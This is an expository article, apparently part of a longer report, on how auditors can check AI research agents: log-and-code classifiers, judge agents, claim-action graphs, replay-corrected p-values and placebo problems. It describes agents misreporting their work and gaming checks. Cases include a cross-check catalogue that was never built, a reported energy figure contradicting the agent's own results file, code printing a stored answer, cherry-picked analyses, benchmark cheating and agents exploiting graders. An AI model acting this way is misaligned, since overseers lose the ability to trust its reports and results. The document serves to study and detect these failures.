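A brief search found no published work that uses Weitzman's reward to train a language model. The most similar rewards are those for task setters in self-play, but they don't require anyone to predict the size of a result.

A first trial could use old machine learning competitions like those in Bansal and colleagues' forecasting study, where the measure, the data and the starting code already exist. One copy of a model could train with coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 3, another with 0.2, 1 and 1.2, and a third with a reward for results alone. If the reward works, the first two copies should meet their targets on unfamiliar competitions about 80% and 20% of the time, respectively. If their final scores are lower than the third copy's, they have probably also learned to stop working once they reach the target.

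## How can an outsider check the criterion an agent chose?

An agent rewarded for meeting its own target has a reason to choose an easy measure or a weak baseline, so someone else has to check its choice. The finished paper is poor evidence for that check. In one AutoResearchEval run, DeepSeek V4 Pro reported that it had catalogued 30 remarks about environment in one historical text and 14 claims about heredity in another, as a cross-check on its main scores. Fei and colleagues found no such catalogue in the code, which held only 21 scores that the agent had assigned itself. A simpler grader, which didn't compare the report with the code, gave the run full marks.

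### What the logs add

Luo and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more than the paper. For each of four flaws, they collected 200 projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, half with the flaw and half without. Where a flaw was rare, they added it by editing a project's code and logs. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each project as having the flaw or not, using detection rules written for the task.

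| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Flaws caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy or unrepresentative benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

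With only the paper, the classifier did about as well as a coin. The logs and code helped with every flaw, but 74% accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because half of these projects were flawed by design. If only one run in ten has a flaw, then

P(flawed, given a flag) = 0.1 × 0.783 / (0.1 × 0.783 + 0.9 × 0.30) ≈ 22%.

More than three quarters of the classifier's flags would be false. It would be better at clearing runs, since only about 3% of those it didn't flag would have the flaw. Checking for all four flaws makes a false alarm more likely. If the errors are independent, a sound project has a 77% chance of at least one flag.

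These figures come from a 2025 model, and a current one would probably do better. But the researchers planted some of the flaws, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

### Sound reports, opposite answers

A paper can mislead its readers without containing an error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 four disputed questions, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The agents had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and differed only in a short paragraph that gave each one a prior belief. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

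The agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration increased support for welfare, and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that it reduced support. The average gap was 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes.

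After a round of criticism and revision, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics then reviewed 40 of them, three people to a report, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78%). The reviewers read summaries about as detailed as a published paper, so they couldn't see the other 99 models. They also agreed only weakly with one another (0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so a pass is fairly weak evidence that an analysis is sound.

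According to the logs, the agents' results were nearly identical in the first round, diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose what to report. Pro-immigration agents were more likely to measure immigration by the number of people arriving, which tended to give positive results. Anti-immigration agents more often used the number of immigrants already living in a country, which tended to give negative results, and a reviewer could accept either measure.

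The effect may not hold for newer models. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same result. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect in the direction of its assigned belief, but GPT-6-Luna still favoured significant results when they asked it for a compelling finding. An auditor who tests only for pressures that influenced earlier models could easily miss this bias.

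### Comparing the report with the files

Fei and colleagues' judge is an agent that receives everything a run leaves behind, including the log, code and data files. It can also see the scoring program and rerun calculations. For every problem it finds, it must give evidence that others can look up, such as a line number or an exact value. In one case, GPT-5 mini reported that a trimmed-down neural network used about 596 picojoules of energy, but its own results file listed 1,191.4, the same as for the untrimmed network.

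To validate the judge, three experts labelled 50 runs, refining the definitions over five rounds until they largely agreed. Fei and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The experts' agreement with one another was 0.85 in the final round. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a single call to the same model given only the transcript. The judge found 81% of the failures that the experts had labelled, and the single call found 64%. The judge also used a structured checklist, so its access to the files may not explain all of the difference.

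Fei and colleagues report agreement only for all 45 labels together. The labels that matter most for a success criterion, such as a measure that misses the objective or a hypothesis that nothing could disprove, take more judgement to apply than spotting a mismatch between two numbers, and agreement on them could be much lower. If the published accuracy figures pool all the labels, the judge applied about 10 labels per run in the validation sample, compared with about 16 across all 800 runs. Either the sample was unusual or the judge applied labels more readily outside it.

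Reading the files isn't always enough, because a file can contain code that never runs. One agent, told to search for a way to reduce errors in a quantum computer, submitted a program that contained a real search but printed a stored answer by default. The search ran only if someone turned on a setting, which the grader left off. An auditor could catch this only by tracing which part of the program had run.

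### Linking claims to actions

Shi and colleagues built Open-Endedness Bench on the principle that only the result of an executed action can support or refute what an agent writes. It turns a run log into a graph in three steps:

1. A language model reads the log a few steps at a time and extracts the agent's actions and its claims, including beliefs and predictions. It has to quote the log for each one, and a program discards any item whose quotation doesn't match word for word.
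2. The model answers narrow questions about these items, such as whether a certain test bears on a certain claim. It answers each question three times, and the majority wins.
3. Ordinary code assembles the graph. Every claim starts as untested and changes to supported or contradicted when a test returns a result.

Most scores are simple fractions, such as the share of experiments whose results the agent read and judged without later withdrawing them as mistakes. A measure doesn't count towards the agent's score if the log contains fewer than five opportunities for the behavior it covers.

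To detect cheating, the model checks whether each action that carries out or changes the work breaks a written rule. Shi and colleagues tested this method on PostTrainBench, in which agents have ten hours to improve a small language model and the benchmark's auditors judge whether they cheated. The method flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors had judged to be cheating. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 59% to nearly 100%.

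It also flagged about a dozen runs that the auditors had not ruled against. Those flags may still be correct, because the auditors looked only for test questions in the training data and for forbidden models. Shi and colleagues' rules also cover rerunning the same recipe with different random seeds and keeping the best score, and reporting a score on part of the test as if it covered the whole. Both practices make a criterion easier to meet, so an auditor would want to know about them.

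The method is fairly stable, since scoring the same log twice changed a score by a median of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also requires many calls to the language model, with a median of 652 per run.

### Replaying the agent

An honest, well-documented search can still produce a misleading p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues' replays show whether an agent favours analyses that look good, and they also provide a corrected p-value. The procedure for correcting a reported p-value, p, is as follows.

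1. Draw many random portions of the data and run the agent's finished code on each. This costs almost nothing.
2. Separate the portions where the analysis gives a p-value of p or lower, which are favourable, from the rest.
3. Replay the agent many times on portions from each group, always with the original prompt.
4. Call the share of replays in which it chooses the same analysis a₁ for the favourable portions and a₀ for the others, and calculate

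corrected p = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in favourable and unfavourable replays, the correction leaves the p-value unchanged. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna reported p = 0.0123, but it chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable replays and only 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is about 0.030, so the finding still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker.

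This check works without any theory of how the agent searches, but it rests on several assumptions. The agent has to describe its analysis accurately, and agents often misreport their work. It has to choose the same analysis fairly often, and a vague request to find something interesting might produce a different one each time. It must also be about as selective with a small portion of the data as with all of it. The data have to come in independent units such as people or restaurants, which rules out most time series. The user must not have rewritten the prompt after seeing early results, because the user's decisions can't be replayed.

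Gunsilius and colleagues tested the correction on data where they knew the right answer. On 99 simulated datasets with no effect, 98% of GPT-6-Luna's findings were significant before the correction and 5.1% after it. When they replaced the real treatment in data from three published studies with a meaningless one, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%. In 19 of the 99 simulated datasets, however, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so the method could not estimate a corrected value.

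Asking the agent to correct its own p-value for the number of analyses it tried would take much less computation than the replay method. But this correction is unreliable because it depends on how many analyses the agent happened to run. GPT-6.1-Sol made the correction unprompted on the minimum-wage data. It counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay method gave 0.053. When the researchers gave it 200 versions of the data with a meaningless treatment, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252.

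Replay suits statistical analyses, where each attempt takes minutes and needs no new data. The simulated test used 640 replays per finding. Repeating the whole sorted-text project once would take 50 training runs, or just over four hours, so 640 repeats would occupy a graphics processor for 111 days.

### Is the bar high enough?

These three methods mostly check honesty. Suppose an agent decides in advance to show that a trained model beats an untrained one, does so and reports it accurately. Its report will match its files. Open-Endedness Bench will count the test as informative, because it is the first result to support a stated claim. The agent will also choose the same test on every replay, so its p-value needs no correction.

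Luo and colleagues' check for easy benchmarks comes closer, because it tests whether the chosen data fit the difficulty and scope of the question, but it wrongly flagged 42% of sound projects.

An auditor could instead check whether, over many experiments, the agent succeeds as often as it predicted. Khaitan and colleagues did this with mathematical conjectures. The check needs a fair number of runs. If an agent claims an 80% chance of success each time but its true success rate is 60%, a standard test at the 5% level has about a 58% chance of detecting the difference after 20 runs and an 87% chance after 40. The auditor also needs a record of every run, including abandoned ones, which a registry could provide.

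Even with a complete record, an auditor can't tell whether an agent forecasts well or sets itself trivial tests. To find out, the auditor needs problems whose answers are already known. Gunsilius and colleagues created some in simulations they designed to test their correction. A fictional job programme had no effect in one set of simulations and raised employment by 6.2 percentage points in another.

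| What counts as success | Success rate with no effect | Success rate with the effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own p-value is below 0.05 | 98% | 100% | 1.0 |
| The corrected p-value is reliably below 0.05 (240 replays) | 2% | 49% | about 25 |
| A test fixed in advance gives p < 0.05 | 5% (by design) | 79% | about 16 |

The last column gives the ratio from Bayes' rule that determines how much a success should change a reader's belief that the programme works. In the top row, a success is no evidence that it works, because the agent finds something significant either way. The figure of 25 is rough because it rests on only two false successes. The corrected test also misses half the real effects. The correction makes real effects harder to detect, and an agent that had fixed its test in advance wouldn't need it.

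The same audit would work for the sorted-text question. The auditor gives the agent two batches of shuffled text, tells it that one follows a promising new ordering, and counts how often it declares success. In other trials, the auditor secretly gives one method extra training time to create a real gain. Twenty placebo projects would take about three and a half days on one graphics processor. Even if the agent declared success in none of them, its true rate of false success could still be as high as 14%, so the audit could reveal a very lenient criterion but couldn't show that a criterion was strict enough. The placebo also has to be convincing. In early experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents noticed that the dataset's description didn't match its size and spent time trying to explain the mismatch.

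Experts can also rate a criterion before anyone knows the result. Reviewers of Registered Reports do this for human researchers. Goel and colleagues' experts did something similar when they compared research plans, but nobody ran the experiments to check whether their ratings predicted the results. To judge how strict a criterion is, a rater should estimate how likely a useless method is to pass and how likely a good one is. Each criterion needs more than one rater, because Miao and colleagues' reviewers agreed little with each other.

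A further possibility is to compare the agent's choice with what others would have chosen. Miao and colleagues do this for finished analyses with what they call the m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t),

where t is the reported result and T is the result of another defensible analysis of the same data, drawn at random. A small m means that few other analyses would have given a result so extreme. For the immigration question, they had agents produce 4,392 analyses that passed review, at a cost of about $100, and compared the human teams' results with them. Of the significant human results, 40% fell among the most extreme 5% of analyses.

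The m-value depends on who supplies the alternatives, and it measures something different from replay. An agent can report an ordinary analysis because of its p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an unremarkable m-value of 0.23 for GPT-6-Luna's immigration finding, but the replays showed that the agent was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when it looked favourable.

An auditor could ask twenty other agents or people to each write a criterion for the same question without seeing any results, then apply all twenty to the agent's data. If the result met the agent's own criterion but only two of the others, the agent's criterion was probably too lenient. Twenty copies of one model might all be too lenient in the same way, so the panel should include different models and some people.

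### When the audit becomes the reward

A developer with a working audit will be tempted to train agents on its score. Fei and colleagues warn that adding a score "just creates a new target to game", and they want a check that the agent doesn't control. Goel and colleagues' planner, for example, learned to exploit its grader.

Each audit in this section has weaknesses. Luo and colleagues' classifier missed 22% of flawed projects and flagged 30% of sound ones. An agent trained to avoid its flags could learn to do better research, or learn which flawed projects the classifier misses. With Open-Endedness Bench, an agent could make many easy predictions and test each one, since every first confirmation counts in its favour. It could also write down fewer ideas, because the benchmark doesn't score how an agent handles contradicted ideas if the log contains fewer than five. Shi and colleagues designed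 the method so that prose alone earns no credit, but they haven't yet tested it on agents trained to raise their scores, and they consider it too expensive for training. Replay would reward an agent for always running the same analysis, however trivial.

A developer can at least find out when this is happening by having a second auditor score the same runs without influencing training, as Goel and colleagues did. The second auditor should use a different model and method.

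Problems with known answers should be harder to game than an auditor's opinion, because there is no grader to persuade. The problems have to include real effects as well as placebos, or the agent could get a perfect score by never declaring success.

### Reasoning that never reaches the log

Even a thorough reader can check only what the log contains. In the one cheating run that Shi and colleagues missed, the agent had built its training data with a script that was missing from the log. The scaffold should therefore do the recording and save every file the agent runs.

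A record of an agent's work can't include reasoning that the model's maker doesn't release. GPT models return only summaries of their reasoning, so when Gunsilius and colleagues counted how often agents compared several results before choosing one, they could give only a minimum. Missing reasoning also makes models hard to compare. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.51 on Open-Endedness Bench's measure of whether experiments answered a question the agent had written down. Shi and colleagues note that a model whose record omits its reasoning will score low on this measure, and that they can't distinguish unrecorded reasoning from reasoning that didn't happen using their method.

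An agent's written reasoning isn't always reliable either. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna described its further regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model", then reported the outcome with the clearest negative estimate. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked at about 30 results and wrote that it had declined to lead with the most striking one. The explanations sound equally scrupulous, but the replays support only Claude's.

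An auditor can test an agent's choice of criterion by changing one detail of the assignment and seeing whether the choice changes. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when Luo and colleagues included invented best accuracies in the prompt, but not when they left those figures out. They could see this without reading any of the agent's reasoning.
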